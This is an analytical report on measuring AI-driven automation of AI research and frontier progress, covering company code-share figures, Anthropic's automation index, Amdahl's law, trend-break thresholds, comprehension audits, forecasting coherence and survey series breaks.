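### The companies' own figures

The best-known figure is the share of code that AI writes. Chan and colleagues report that AI wrote 50% of new code at Google, citing its parent company's earnings call for the last quarter of 2025. By October 2026, *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) listed Google, Anthropic and OpenAI as each reporting 75% or more.

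These shares depend on what each company counts. In January, Fortune (2026) reported that AI wrote all of one Anthropic engineer's code, about 90% of the code for Claude Code, and 70–90% of the code across the company. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* had earlier disputed a claim of 90% for the whole company. Anthropic's later figure, over 80% in May 2026, covers lines merged into its main codebase, while its leaders' estimate of 90% or more also includes scripts and experimental code. Both figures could be right. For example, if AI wrote 800 of 1,000 merged lines and all of another 1,000 lines of scripts, it would have written 80% of the merged code and 90% of the total.

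Anthropic's figure of 80% is probably too low, even as a share of merged code. The typical engineer there merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. If Claude wrote only 80% of it, the other 20% would be 1.6 times an engineer's entire daily output in 2024, although engineers now type much less. Anthropic explains that its system for attributing code has gaps, and that the remainder includes code generated by other software.

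Anthropic's R&D Automation Index, which covers more than code, uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works with no human involvement. At AL3, AI "collaborates", doing large pieces of a task under close direction. At AL4, it "leads", completing most of the task from a general request while a person supervises. The share of work at AL4 rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. More than 90% was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5.

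IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes how Anthropic built the index. The company drew about 15,000 tasks from its July work records and grouped them into 542 categories at several levels of detail. Claude then researched how staff carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model assigned each an automation level.

The cut-off at AL4 may make the rise to 26% look more sudden than the underlying change was. Suppose the degree of automation follows a bell curve across tasks, and the whole curve shifts steadily towards more automation. If one shift raises the share of tasks above the cut-off from 1% to 26%, a second shift of the same size would raise it to about 85%. The share would then rise more slowly as it approached 100%, even if the curve kept moving at the same speed.

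Anthropic also has a test that doesn't depend on anyone's judgment. It gives each new model code that trains a small AI model and asks for a version that runs as fast as possible and still passes the same checks. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. These results show a large improvement at one kind of well-defined task. The size of the gain depends on how inefficient the starting code is, so the results don't mean that Anthropic trains its real models 52 times as fast.

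OpenAI announced in September that, by its own measurements, it had an "automated research intern". The term means a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The definition sets no minimum success rate and no limit on human help. Success rates generally rose between January and July, but over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one human intervention.

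An AI classifier judged whether OpenAI's agents had succeeded, and OpenAI left out tasks with uncertain outcomes. This could inflate the success rate. For example, if agents succeeded at 60 tasks, failed at 20, and had uncertain outcomes on another 20, the reported rate would be 75%, but the true rate would be 60% if all the uncertain tasks were failures.

| Series | Value | Who or what rated it |
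|---|---|---|
| Google: new code written by AI | 75% or more | The company's own count |
| Anthropic: merged code written by Claude | Over 80% (May 2026) | The company's attribution software |
| Anthropic: research work that Claude "leads" | 26% (August 2026) | Claude |
| Anthropic: speed-up of training code | About 52x (April 2026) | A timer and fixed correctness checks |
| Anthropic: output with AI, relative to none | 4x (median, March 2026) | 130 research staff |
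| OpenAI: agent workdays per human workday | 3.1 (mid-August 2026) | Usage records |
| OpenAI: success on researchers' tasks | Generally rising (January to July 2026) | An AI classifier |

None of these series can show which company is further ahead, because no two companies count the same thing.

AI raters may or may not be biased, so companies should test them on cases with a known answer. Anthropic did this in a study of research decisions. It collected 129 cases in which a researcher had gone down an unproductive path, and asked models for a better next step. In 64% of them, a Claude judge that could see how the work turned out preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the researcher's. In another 127 cases, where the researcher had chosen well, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time, so it was not simply favouring AI. For the automation index, people could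 rate a random sample of the tasks and compare their ratings with Claude's.

### From automated tasks to faster research

A company in which AI leads 26% of research is not necessarily doing research 26% faster. If AI makes a fraction *f* of the work *s* times as fast and the rest stays the same, the overall speed-up is

$$S = \frac{1}{(1-f) + f/s}$$

Amdahl's law, which comes from computing, says that speeding up one part of a process speeds up the whole only in proportion to the time that part took. If the work that takes up 30% of research time is done five times as fast, research as a whole becomes 1.32 times as fast. Even if that work took no time, research would be only 1.43 times as fast, because the other 70% would take as long as before.

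The law also matters when interpreting time records. After the fivefold speed-up, the automated tasks take only 8% of the working day. A company that started tracking time then might think AI had affected only a small part of the job.

Applying the formula to Anthropic's index requires figures that the index doesn't contain. If the 26% of work that Claude leads took 26% of researchers' time, and nothing else changed, automating it could make research at most 1.35 times as fast. But Claude also collaborates on another 64% or so. If the work it leads went ten times as fast, the work it collaborates on went twice as fast, and the remaining 10% didn't change, research as a whole would go 2.2 times as fast. These speeds are made up, and other plausible choices would give quite different answers.

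Each increase in automation speeds up research more as automation nears completion. If AI does 90% of the work in almost no time, research can go up to ten times as fast. At 95% it can go up to twenty times as fast, so a five-point rise doubles the maximum speed. A rise from 30% to 35% would lift the maximum only from 1.43 to 1.54 times. Chan and colleagues therefore warn that automating the last bottleneck could speed up progress dramatically while barely changing the metrics. Waiting for full automation would still be a mistake, because research could accelerate substantially before then. METR criticised Anthropic's risk report for overlooking this possibility.

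Amdahl's law assumes that people keep doing the same work, but with AI they also take on tasks they would otherwise have skipped. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that reduced one class of errors a thousandfold. The engineer in charge estimated that the fixes would have taken a person four years. If nobody would have spent that long on them, Anthropic gained the fixes but did not save four years of work.

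Faster researchers don't produce proportionally faster progress, because experiments also need computing power. Anthropic's safety policy, which Anterola and colleagues quote, gives the example of a year in which computing and algorithmic efficiency each grow threefold, for a combined gain of 9 times. Doubling the rate of progress would mean fitting two such years into one, for a gain of 81 times (9 × 9). If computing still grew only threefold, efficiency would have to grow 27-fold, which is three years of growth at the original rate (3 × 3 × 3). Algorithmic progress would therefore have to triple in speed for total progress to double.

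### Testing for a break in the trend

Another approach is to measure whether companies' models are improving faster than before, regardless of how the companies do their research. Anterola and colleagues base a threshold on this, using three companies' policies. Anthropic's criterion is double the rate of progress expected without significant help from AI, if automation could plausibly account for much of the increase. OpenAI's is producing a new generation of model in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. Google DeepMind's refers to progress "substantially accelerating from historical rates".

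Both numerical criteria amount to one extra year of progress. A year at double speed produces two years of progress instead of one, and three months at five times the normal speed produce 15 months of progress instead of three. Anterola and colleagues chose the second criterion, a fivefold speedup for at least three months, as a minimum that all three companies have in effect already accepted.

Their procedure needs a measure of progress, for which they suggest the Epoch Capabilities Index, and a baseline rate *r*₀ fitted to a company's models over a fixed period such as 2024. If the baseline period kept moving forward, steady acceleration would raise the baseline too, and the test might never detect it. The final step compares a new model with an earlier one from the same company, released at least three months before:

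$$r = \frac{C_{\text{new}} - C_{\text{old}}}{t_{\text{new}} - t_{\text{old}}}, \qquad \text{threshold crossed if } \frac{r}{r_0} \ge 5$$

Here *C* is a model's index score and *t* is its release date. On Anthropic's own version of the index, Claude Mythos Preview scored 161 in April 2026, and Claude Opus 4.5, released 134 days earlier, scored 145. Scores therefore rose at a rate of 43.6 points a year. The baseline rate, from two earlier Claude models, was 16.4 points a year, so the ratio was 2.66. Anterola and colleagues conclude that Mythos Preview did not cross the threshold.

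A ratio of 2.66 is above Anthropic's doubling, but it covers less than five months and depends on four scores that Anterola and colleagues read off a chart. If each score were off by 2 points, the ratio could be as low as 1.6 or as high as 4.4. The result is therefore good evidence against a fivefold acceleration but weak evidence for a twofold one.

A simpler case shows how precise the scores must be. Suppose the index normally rises 15 points a year. The expected rise over six months is 7.5 points, so a rise of 15 would suggest that the rate had doubled. If each of the two scores has a standard error of *e*, the difference between them has a standard error of √2 × *e*. The extra 7.5 points amount to at least two standard errors only if *e* is at most about 2.7 points.

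| Acceleration | Normal step | Accelerated step | Largest error per score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2x for three months | 3.75 | 7.5 | 1.3 |
| 2x for six months | 7.5 | 15 | 2.7 |
| 2x for a year | 15 | 30 | 5.3 |
| 5x for three months | 3.75 | 18.75 | 5.3 |

Even at these limits, a test that requires two standard errors would miss about half of real accelerations. The table also leaves out errors in the baseline and normal variation in when models are released. A doubling of the pace is therefore hard to confirm within a few months, but a fivefold acceleration would be much easier to detect.

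Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5.5 reports no sustained twofold acceleration. Epoch AI's public index has risen fairly steadily since late 2024, which fits that conclusion for the industry as a whole. The jump to Mythos Preview may have been a short-lived burst, or partly measurement error.

A break in the trend could come from AI automating research, or from a company suddenly training with far more computing power. To distinguish these causes, Anterola and colleagues suggest checking whether computing power also departed from its trend, and whether scores on AI research tasks sped up too. They add that faster progress might justify extra safeguards whatever its cause, since risks such as cyberattacks would also arrive sooner. This is a good reason to act on the threshold, but the cause still matters, because a jump that came from buying chips should fade when the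 buying slows, whereas one that came from automation could lead to further acceleration.

The test also has a lag, because a new model's score reflects research done before that model could help. The model's own contribution to research will appear only in later models' scores.

### When the figures should lead to action

The three companies' policies tie safeguards to the rate of progress or to what a model can do, but no safeguards are tied to the newer series on automation. Bodkin and colleagues point out that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has proposed a value at which these figures would trigger limits. For example, nobody has announced what Anthropic should do if Claude leads 50% of its research, or what OpenAI should do if its agents work ten days for every human day.

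A limit on the share of work that AI leads would be hard to justify, because the same share could be safe with thorough review and dangerous without it. AI can also lead work that nobody understands, because the supervisor has to correct and approve the work but can do so without knowing how it functions.

Bodkin and colleagues would instead test understanding directly, through what they call a comprehension audit. Independent auditors would choose a piece of research and ask the people responsible to explain it without AI assistance. If they couldn't, work on it would stop until they could, and repeated failures would suspend the unit's authority to release anything. The people responsible would need to understand the design and the code's behavior thoroughly, but they would not have to explain a model's internal workings any better than the rest of the field can.

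Auditors would still have to agree on a pass mark, and a company could prepare its staff for the questions. But auditors would not need to examine every contribution. If staff failed to understand one contribution in ten, auditing 20 chosen at random would have an 88% chance of finding at least one such case.

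## Working with nested measures

On Anthropic's automation scale, Claude leads 26% of research work, which is part of the more than 90% on which it at least collaborates. Measures are nested, like these two, when one is a part, a subset or a stricter version of another. Nesting limits how far the figures can move apart, which helps forecasters catch mistakes. It can also mislead them, because one steady change in AI may look like slow growth in one measure and very fast growth in another.

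### Four kinds of nesting

- Subsets: every model trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP is also one of the models trained with more than 10²⁵.
- Stricter versions: a model's 80% time horizon applies a higher standard of success than its 50% horizon to the same tasks.
- Totals and parts: a company's revenue is the sum of what its products earn.
- Question trees: a forecaster splits a broad question, such as whether tensions between the United States and China will rise, into narrower ones about trade or visas.

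A measure is related by definition to its subsets, its stricter versions and any total that includes it. For example, no model can exceed 10²⁶ FLOP without exceeding 10²⁵. Causal links, such as the one between training compute and capability, have exceptions. GPT-5 outperformed GPT-4.5 on many tasks, very likely with less training compute. Question trees often mix the two kinds of link. A yes to "Will trade fall and visas fall?" guarantees a yes to "Will trade fall?", but falling trade is only evidence of rising tension, since a recession could also cause it.

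Nested measures aren't independent evidence. If developers release ten more models above 10²⁶ FLOP, the count above 10²⁵ also includes all ten. Citing both increases as separate signs of growth counts the same ten models twice.

### Counting models above a threshold

Suppose that developers release 100 models a year and that the logarithm (base 10) of their training compute follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The centre of the curve moves from 24 to 25 in two years, so typical compute grows tenfold. The number of models above a threshold is

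$$\text{count} = 100 \times \Phi(m - T)$$

where *m* is the centre of the curve, *T* is the logarithm of the threshold, and Φ(*x*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *x*. The table continues the same trend for another two years. Its last column uses a threshold that moves with the frontier. It assumes that the largest runs use 100 times the typical amount of compute, and counts models with at least a tenth of that.

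| Year | Typical compute (FLOP) | Above 10²⁵ | Above 10²⁶ | Above a tenth of the largest runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁴ | 16 | 2 | 16 |
| 1 | 10²⁴·⁵ | 31 | 7 | 16 |
| 2 | 10²⁵ | 50 | 16 | 16 |
| 3 | 10²⁵·⁵ | 69 | 31 | 16 |
| 4 | 10²⁶ | 84 | 50 | 16 |

In the first two years, the count above 10²⁵ roughly triples and the count above 10²⁶ grows sevenfold, while the count above the moving threshold stays the same. Compute grows at a steady rate throughout. The count above 10²⁶ grows faster because that threshold starts further out in the tail of the curve, where a small shift makes a large proportional difference. It also matches the count above 10²⁵ from two years earlier, so in this example the lower threshold's count is a leading indicator of the higher one's.

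### Forecasts of frontier model counts

Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast that between 103 and 306 models will exceed 10²⁵ FLOP of training compute by the end of 2028, and between 45 and 148 will exceed 10²⁶ (90% intervals). They expect each year to add more such models than the year before. When the threshold is instead a tenth of the largest training run so far, their median forecast is nearly flat, at 14 to 16 models a year from 2025 to 2028.

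The top of the interval for models above 10²⁶, 148, is higher than the bottom of the interval for models above 10²⁵, 103. This is consistent with the subset rule, which applies within any one possible future. A future with 148 models above 10²⁶ would have at least 148 above 10²⁵.

Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) counts only notable models, such as those that advanced the state of the art or were highly cited. Its median forecast is that about 30 models will exceed 10²⁶ FLOP by the start of 2027, with about 10 in a conservative scenario and 80 in an aggressive one. The median scenario assumes that the compute of the largest run grows 4.6-fold a year and that the number of notable models with compute estimates grows 18% a year.

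These forecasts are hard to check because developers rarely publish their compute. Epoch AI has listed 33 models above 10²⁵ FLOP, the latest from mid-2025. If that count is right, reaching the bottom of Kumar and Manning's interval, 103 models by the end of 2028, would take about 20 new models a year. The list grew by about 14 a year after GPT-4's release in March 2023, so this would be only a modest increase in pace.

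Only two models on the list, Grok-3 and Claude Opus 4, have estimates above 10²⁶ FLOP, and the estimate for Claude Opus 4 is speculative. Another eight have no numerical estimate. Epoch AI also names 22 models that it thinks are below 10²⁵ FLOP but can't rule out being above it, so the count of 33 could be as high as 55. Its method can put a model on the wrong side of the 10²⁵ threshold. In a test on Qwen-2.5 72B, which used 7.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, the method estimated 1.5 × 10²⁵ from benchmark scores.

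IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said in December 2026 that most of the Claude models released that year were trained with less than 10²⁶ FLOP, some with much less, and that these included models that had advanced the frontier. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, adds that the figure includes post-training. A commenter there points out that "most" does not rule out larger models, such as Mythos and Fable.

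McCandlish's statement is a reason to expect fewer than 30 models above 10²⁶ FLOP at the start of 2027, since Anthropic is one of the few companies able to train them. The count could still reach 30, because other developers may train less efficiently, as McCandlish believes. His statement also shows that a count of models above that threshold can miss some leading systems.

A threshold relative to the frontier keeps the number of models above it manageable, but it can move suddenly. Before February 2025, the largest run with an estimate on Epoch AI's list was Gemini 1.0 Ultra's, at 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so a threshold at a tenth of the largest run would have been 5 × 10²⁴. Grok-3, at 4.6 × 10²⁶, would have raised it ninefold in a day, to 4.6 × 10²⁵. A new model trained with as much compute as GPT-4o (3.8 × 10²⁵) would have been well above the old threshold but below the new one, though no less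 capable.

The definition of the frontier can also change. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* labels a model "frontier" if it was among the ten largest by training compute when it came out. An earlier version of Epoch AI's database page used the five largest. Any model in the top five is also in the top ten, so the wider definition can only add models. A count that used the old definition for early years and the new one for later years would therefore show false growth.

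### Success at 50% and at 80%

METR's curve, which relates a model's success rate to the length of a task, also fixes the relation between its two horizons:

$$\frac{h_{50}}{h_{80}} = 2^{\,\ln 4/\beta}$$

If a model has a 50% horizon of 289 minutes, close to METR's figure for Claude Opus 4.5, and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes, the ratio between them is 10.7, or 3.42 doublings. Its *β* is therefore 1.386 / 3.42, or about 0.41. If *β* rises to 0.6 and the 50% horizon stays the same, the ratio falls to about 5 and the 80% horizon rises to 58 minutes.

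| Success rate | Horizon with *β* = 0.41 | Horizon with *β* = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 2 minutes | 10 minutes |
| 80% | 27 minutes | 58 minutes |
| 50% | 289 minutes | 289 minutes |
| 20% | 52 hours | 24 hours |

The 80% horizon alone would show more than a doubling, while the 50% horizon alone would show no progress, and both are correct readings of the same curve. The model has become more reliable on short tasks and less likely to succeed on very long ones.

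The choice of success rate should therefore depend on the consequences of failure. An employer who can't check the work needs the 80% horizon or a stricter one. An attacker who can try again after each failure may accept a 20% success rate, and the change in *β* has cut the 20% horizon by more than half. A government that tracks only strict horizons could wrongly conclude that this model is more dangerous in every respect.

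The order of two models can also depend on which horizon is used. A model with a 50% horizon of 150 minutes and a *β* of 0.6 has an 80% horizon of about 30 minutes. Compared with the model whose horizons are 289 and 27 minutes, it is well behind at 50% and slightly ahead at 80%. If *β* is the same for all models, the two horizons always rank them identically and double at the same rate, so publishing both adds no information.

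### Totals and their parts

The growth rate of a total is the average of its parts' growth rates, weighted by their shares at the start of the period. If a company has $80 million in sales from an old product growing 10% a year and $20 million from a new one whose sales double every year, its total sales grow 28% in the first year.

| Year | Old product | New product | Total | Growth of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
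| 0 | 80 | 20 | 100 | |
| 1 | 88 | 40 | 128 | 28% |
| 2 | 96.8 | 80 | 176.8 | 38% |
| 3 | 106.5 | 160 | 266.5 | 51% |

The total's growth rate rises each year, although neither product's does. The new product's share of the total rises from 20% to 31% and then 45%, so its growth rate has more effect on the total each year. If both products kept growing at their current rates, the total's growth rate would keep rising towards 100% a year.

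A total's growth can even speed up while the growth of one of its parts slows. If the new product's growth fell from 100% to 80% in the second year, the total would still grow by 32%, compared with 28% the year before. An analyst who saw only the total might report an acceleration in AI revenue while demand for the newest product was weakening. The same arithmetic applies to cloud companies' capital expenditure, only part of which goes on AI, so a change in that total's growth rate is weak evidence of a change in AI spending.

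### Keeping forecasts coherent

Forecasts are coherent when they obey the relations that the definitions impose. The count above 10²⁶ can't exceed the count above 10²⁵, and the 80% horizon can't exceed the 50% horizon. Parts must add up to their total. The probability of an event by 2028 can't be lower than its probability by 2027.

Forecasters often break these rules when they extend each trend separately. Suppose the 50% horizon in the example doubles every six months and the 80% horizon every four. The 80% horizon starts 3.42 doublings behind and closes the gap by one doubling a year, so it would overtake the 50% horizon after about three years and five months. That is impossible, so at least one of the trends has to change before then.

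Forecasters can often choose quantities that can't conflict. For example, they can predict the number of models above 10²⁵ and the share of those models above 10²⁶, instead of two overlapping counts. The share must be between 0% and 100%. Similarly, for horizons, they can forecast the 50% horizon and *β*, as long as *β* stays positive.

A forecaster working with a total and its parts has to decide which to predict first. *Forecasting hierarchies*, a textbook chapter on predicting demand for products, compares several methods. Bottom-up forecasting predicts each part and adds up the results. It can capture differences in how the parts behave, and an error in one part's forecast doesn't affect the forecasts for the others. But data for small parts are often noisy or mostly zeros, as monthly incident counts for each AI developer would be.

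Top-down forecasting predicts the total and then divides it among the parts, often in their historical proportions. The total is usually less noisy than the parts, but any error in forecasting it affects every part, and so does any change in the proportions. For the company above, a top-down forecast made after one year that repeats the 28% growth gives a total of $164 million for year 2. Splitting that total according to the latest shares gives the new product $51 million, but it actually earns $80 million. Extending each product's own growth rate gives the right answer. A middle-out forecast starts at a level in between, such as product groups, then adds those forecasts up to get the total and divides them to get the individual products.

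Reconciliation uses forecasts made at every level and adjusts them until they agree. Suppose separate forecasts put the two parts at 60 and 30 and the total at 100, so the parts fall 10 short. If all three forecasts are equally reliable, the smallest adjustment (in squared terms) raises each part by 3.3 and lowers the total by 3.3, which gives 63.3 + 33.3 = 96.7 after rounding. If some forecasts are less reliable and their errors are independent, each should absorb

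$$\text{adjustment}_i = \text{gap} \times \frac{v_i}{\sum_j v_j}$$

where *v* is the variance of a forecast's error. The least reliable forecast moves the most.

*Forecasting hierarchies* tests the methods on three simulated products, one with a trend, one with a seasonal pattern and one with neither. The figures are average percentage errors over a year of data withheld from the methods.

| Method | Trend | Seasonal | Neither | Total |
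|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bottom-up | 9.5% | 3.3% | 6.4% | 5.9% |
| Top-down | 10.2% | 8.0% | 8.9% | 3.5% |
| Reconciled | 7.0% | 2.2% | 5.3% | 3.8% |

Top-down forecasting was slightly better than the other methods for the total but the worst for every product, because it predicted a flat line for all of them. Reconciliation was the best for each product and nearly the best for the total. This is only one small simulation, though according to the chapter, reconciliation is often more accurate in practice. Reconciled forecasts can still be badly wrong if they all rest on the same mistaken assumption.

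Adding up median forecasts can also give the wrong total. Suppose two developers each have an independent 40% chance of releasing a model above 10²⁶ FLOP next year. The median forecast for each developer is zero releases, but the chance of at least one release is 64%, so the median for the total is one. Expected values do add up (0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8), so a forecaster who needs the parts to match the total should use them.

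### Weights in a composite

A composite indicator combines several measures into one number. Governments have long used composites to compare countries, and *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators*, by Nardo, Saisana and colleagues, gives technical guidance on building them for subjects such as competitiveness and innovation. Unlike a natural total, such as dollars from two products, a composite requires someone to choose the weights, because there is no natural way to add measures such as a refusal rate and a truthfulness score.

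The weights can determine whether an index rises or falls. Suppose a safety index averages how often a model refuses harmful requests and how often it answers harmless ones that look suspicious. These rates tend to move in opposite directions, so a new model might gain 10 points on the first and lose 10 on the second. The index then rises by 4 points if refusal has 70% of the weight and falls by 4 if it has 30%. With equal weights, the index stays the same despite a large change in behaviour, so whoever publishes it should also publish both rates.

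Equal weights may not give equal influence, either. If one component ranges from 0 to 100 across models and another only from 45 to 55, the first will almost entirely determine the ranking. Dividing each component by its usual variation removes this imbalance, but then a trivial change in a normally stable component can look large.

### Scenario trees in CSET's Foretell

Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) built question trees for a forecasting project called Foretell. CSET's *Introducing Foretell* (2020) describes three levels. A scenario is a broad account of what the world might look like in three to seven years. A predictor is a trend that would suggest the world is moving towards that scenario, and a metric is something that tracks the predictor and can be counted over the next three to 18 months.

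*Future Indices* (Page, Aiken and Murdick, 2020) applied the method to three scenarios for 2025. In "Tense Economic-Security Balance", the AI industry booms while tensions between the United States and China rise. In "Virtually Integrated", the industry booms and tensions fall. In "Domestic & Securitized", tensions rise and the industry declines. The metrics for rising tension were trade, visas for Chinese nationals with exceptional skills, American opinion of China, and Chinese incursions into Japanese airspace.

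Foretell had about 1,000 registered forecasters, mainly graduate students. For each metric, CSET compared their average forecast with a projection from past data:

$$\text{trend departure} = \frac{\text{forecast} - \text{projection}}{\text{width of the projection's 95\% interval}}$$

For example, the projection for trade between the two countries in 2020 was $635 billion, with an interval $151 billion wide. The crowd's forecast was $510 billion, a departure of −0.8 interval widths from the projection. Actual trade was $560 billion, a departure of −0.5, so the crowd's error was 0.3 interval widths and the projection's was 0.5.

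CSET later reported results for the first 16 metrics to resolve. The crowd's average error was 0.34, compared with 0.56 for the projections (the same report gives 0.55 elsewhere). The crowd was closer on eight metrics and the projection on three. CSET counted the other five as ties because the errors differed by less than 0.1. This evidence is encouraging but limited, because a split at least this uneven would occur about 23% of the time if the two methods were equally good. For some questions, forecasters could also have seen data from part of the period they were predicting.

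Even accurate forecasts of metrics may be weak evidence about a scenario, because the tree loses information at every level. The scenarios omit a world in which tensions fall and the AI industry declines, an outcome CSET judged unlikely. Several predictors do not distinguish between the remaining scenarios. For example, rising tension and growing Department of Defense spending on AI research each point to both "Tense Economic-Security Balance" and "Domestic & Securitized", which differ mainly in commercial investment.

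Metrics are also imperfect measures of their predictors. Trade can fall because of a pandemic rather than a political dispute, which is partly why CSET wanted several metrics for each predictor. If a metric has a correlation of 0.7 with its predictor, the predictor has a correlation of 0.7 with the scenario, and the metric is related to the scenario only through the predictor, then the metric's correlation with the scenario is 0.49. The metric therefore accounts for about a quarter of the variation in the scenario.

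Converting a metric to its departure from trend also discards its level. A quantity that grows as projected has a departure of zero, however fast it grows. This suits an analyst looking for surprises, but in AI the established trend may itself be dangerous. If time horizons kept doubling every four months, they would score zero on this measure even as they reached tasks that take a person years.

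Errors at the bottom of the tree also affect the measures above them. In October 2020, Page and colleagues thought the two scenarios with rising tension were most likely, partly because the crowd expected defence spending on AI to exceed its trend. When the metrics resolved, contracts and grants were both below the projection. The crowd's other large errors were on facial recognition, where it expected funding and media controversy to follow their trends, but both fell sharply.

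Recombining the branches requires choosing weights. The four tension metrics had departures of 0.9, 1.1, 0.5 and 0, with positive numbers meaning more tension, and their simple average is 0.6. If trade counts for 50%, airspace incursions for 10% and the other two for 20% each, the average is 0.8. Page and colleagues were willing to combine metrics this way, but advised against combining predictors into a score for each scenario until they had more metrics and predictors, because a second round of averaging would magnify the errors.

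In Page and colleagues' table, the five predictors for "Virtually Integrated" had departures of −0.6, −0.2, 0.2, −0.3 and 5.2, where positive numbers favour the scenario. Their simple average is about 0.9, which would have made "Virtually Integrated" the leading scenario, well ahead of "Tense Economic-Security Balance" at 0.3. Nearly all of that score came from one metric, the share of software engineering jobs that allowed remote work, which had jumped during the pandemic. The median was −0.2, and Page and colleagues, who read the predictors one by one, concluded that the world was moving away from that scenario.

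A tree with conditional probabilities would avoid arbitrary weights. Suppose a forecaster thinks a metric has a 40% chance of passing some level, and gives a scenario a 50% chance if it does and a 20% chance if it doesn't. To be coherent, the forecaster's overall probability for the scenario must be

$$0.4 \times 0.5 + 0.6 \times 0.2 = 0.32$$

If the two conditional probabilities were 33% and 31% instead, the answer would hardly change the forecast, and the metric would not be worth collecting for that purpose. The conditional probabilities are still judgments, but other people can see and dispute them.

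## Keeping a series comparable when tests, definitions or reporting change

A trend line is useful only if all its points measure the same thing. Few AI series stay the same for long, because testers replace tests that have become too easy and statistical offices reword their questions. These changes often produce a series break, which is a jump or bend caused by a change in measurement or reporting.

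### Diagnosing a jump or bend

A jump in a series may come from a change in the activity itself, the instrument (the test, question or method of calculation), the reporting (who publishes figures, and how soon) or the incentive (what people gain from a particular value). It makes sense to check the instrument first, since reading a changelog takes minutes.

1. Find the date of the break and list every change of version, wording, grader or sample around it. A jump within a single period usually points to the instrument, because activity rarely changes that fast.
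2. Measure some unchanged cases both ways, such as old models on the new test. If their values move, the instrument is responsible for at least part of the jump.
3. Redraw the series using only the companies that reported throughout, and date events by when they happened. If the jump disappears, the reporting changed.
4. Find out whether a reward or rule began shortly before the break, and look at a related measure that nobody rewards. At companies with token leaderboards, for example, token counts rose far more than finished work.
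5. Compare what is left with a series that has a different instrument and source. If both moved at about the same time, the activity probably changed.

Several causes can operate at once, in which case their effects multiply:

$$\text{observed ratio} = \text{activity} \times \text{instrument} \times \text{reporting} \times \text{incentive}$$

Suppose a new law doubles the share of incidents that companies report, and recorded incidents then triple. If nothing else about how incidents are measured has changed, actual incidents have grown 1.5-fold.

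### The Census question on AI use

The US Census Bureau surveys American firms every two weeks. From September 2023 it asked whether they had used AI "in producing goods or services". The share answering yes rose from 3.7% at the start to 10% by September 2025. On 17 November 2025 the bureau broadened the question to AI use "in any of its business functions". Goldschlag, of the Economic Innovation Group, reports that the share that month was 17.3%. *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future*, published by the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis in August 2026, reports that the share answering yes to the new question rose from 18% to 22% in eight months.

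The change in wording explains most of the jump in November. The St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* (2026) notes that only 21% of AI-using firms in the European Union use AI in production, while 35% use it in marketing and sales, a purpose the old American question probably missed. AI use was also growing, but Poleg estimates in *Business AI adoption accelerated before the survey changed* that the old series was rising by only 4.4 percentage points a year. At that rate it would have risen 0.7 points in two months, which leaves about 6.6 points of the 7.3-point jump to the change in wording.

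On the same day, the bureau also added a set of extra questions about AI, which ran until 8 February, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Business Trends and Outlook Survey Data Release* (2026). These could have reminded firms of uses they would otherwise have forgotten. But the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) shows the main series between 17% and 20% from December to May, so removing the extra questions doesn't seem to have had much effect.

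Growth in the old series also sped up, and this is more likely to reflect a change in activity. Poleg finds that growth rose from 1.2 to 4.4 points a year around August 2024, while the wording stayed the same. Poleg calls the result exploratory because a computer search chose the date, and such searches can find breaks in noise. However, the survey also asks firms whether they expect to use AI within six months. Goldschlag found that expectations started to climb in August 2024 and that actual use sped up about six months later. The Federal Reserve (2026) adds that at the start of 2025 about 9% of firms planned to use AI within six months, and that adoption at the end of June matched this. The same survey measures expected and actual use, so a fault in its sample could affect both.

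### Testing the constant-ratio assumption

A simple correction for the new question wording puts growth in AI use since 2023 at 3.3-fold, compared with 5.9-fold in the uncorrected figures, which rise from 3.7% to 22%. The correction assumes that the new question always gives 1.8 times the old one's answer, since the share was about 10% just before the change and 18% just after. The 22% then corresponds to 12.2% on the old question.

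The ratio of 1.8 is probably a little high, because it includes real growth between the two readings as well as the effect of the wording. Based on Poleg's trend, the old question would have given about 10.7% in November, when the new one gave 17.3%. The table compares conversions based on these two figures with the simpler ones.

| Assumption | 22% converted to the old question | Growth since September 2023 |
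|---|---|---|
| The questions are equivalent | 22% | 5.9x |
| Constant ratio, 10% to 18% | 12.2% | 3.3x |
| Constant ratio, 10.7% to 17.3% | 13.6% | 3.7x |
| Constant difference of 6.6 points | 15.4% | 4.2x |

One change of wording can't show which conversion is right. Extending the old series at 4.4 points a year gives about 14% in August 2026, which is closest to the third row, though the trend may not have continued. A constant ratio can't hold forever, because at 1.8 the new question's figure would pass 100% once the old one's passed 56%.

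Applying a ratio from one survey to another can produce large errors. Across European countries, the share of firms using AI for any purpose is on average five times the share using it in production. The St. Louis Fed used this pattern to predict how many American firms used AI for any purpose. It predicted 34% based on the 7% that used AI in production in early 2025, and 45.4% based on October's 10%. The American survey's new question about use for any purpose put the share at 17%. One likely reason for the gap is that the European survey lists eight AI technologies, which may prompt more firms to say yes, while the American survey asks a single general question.

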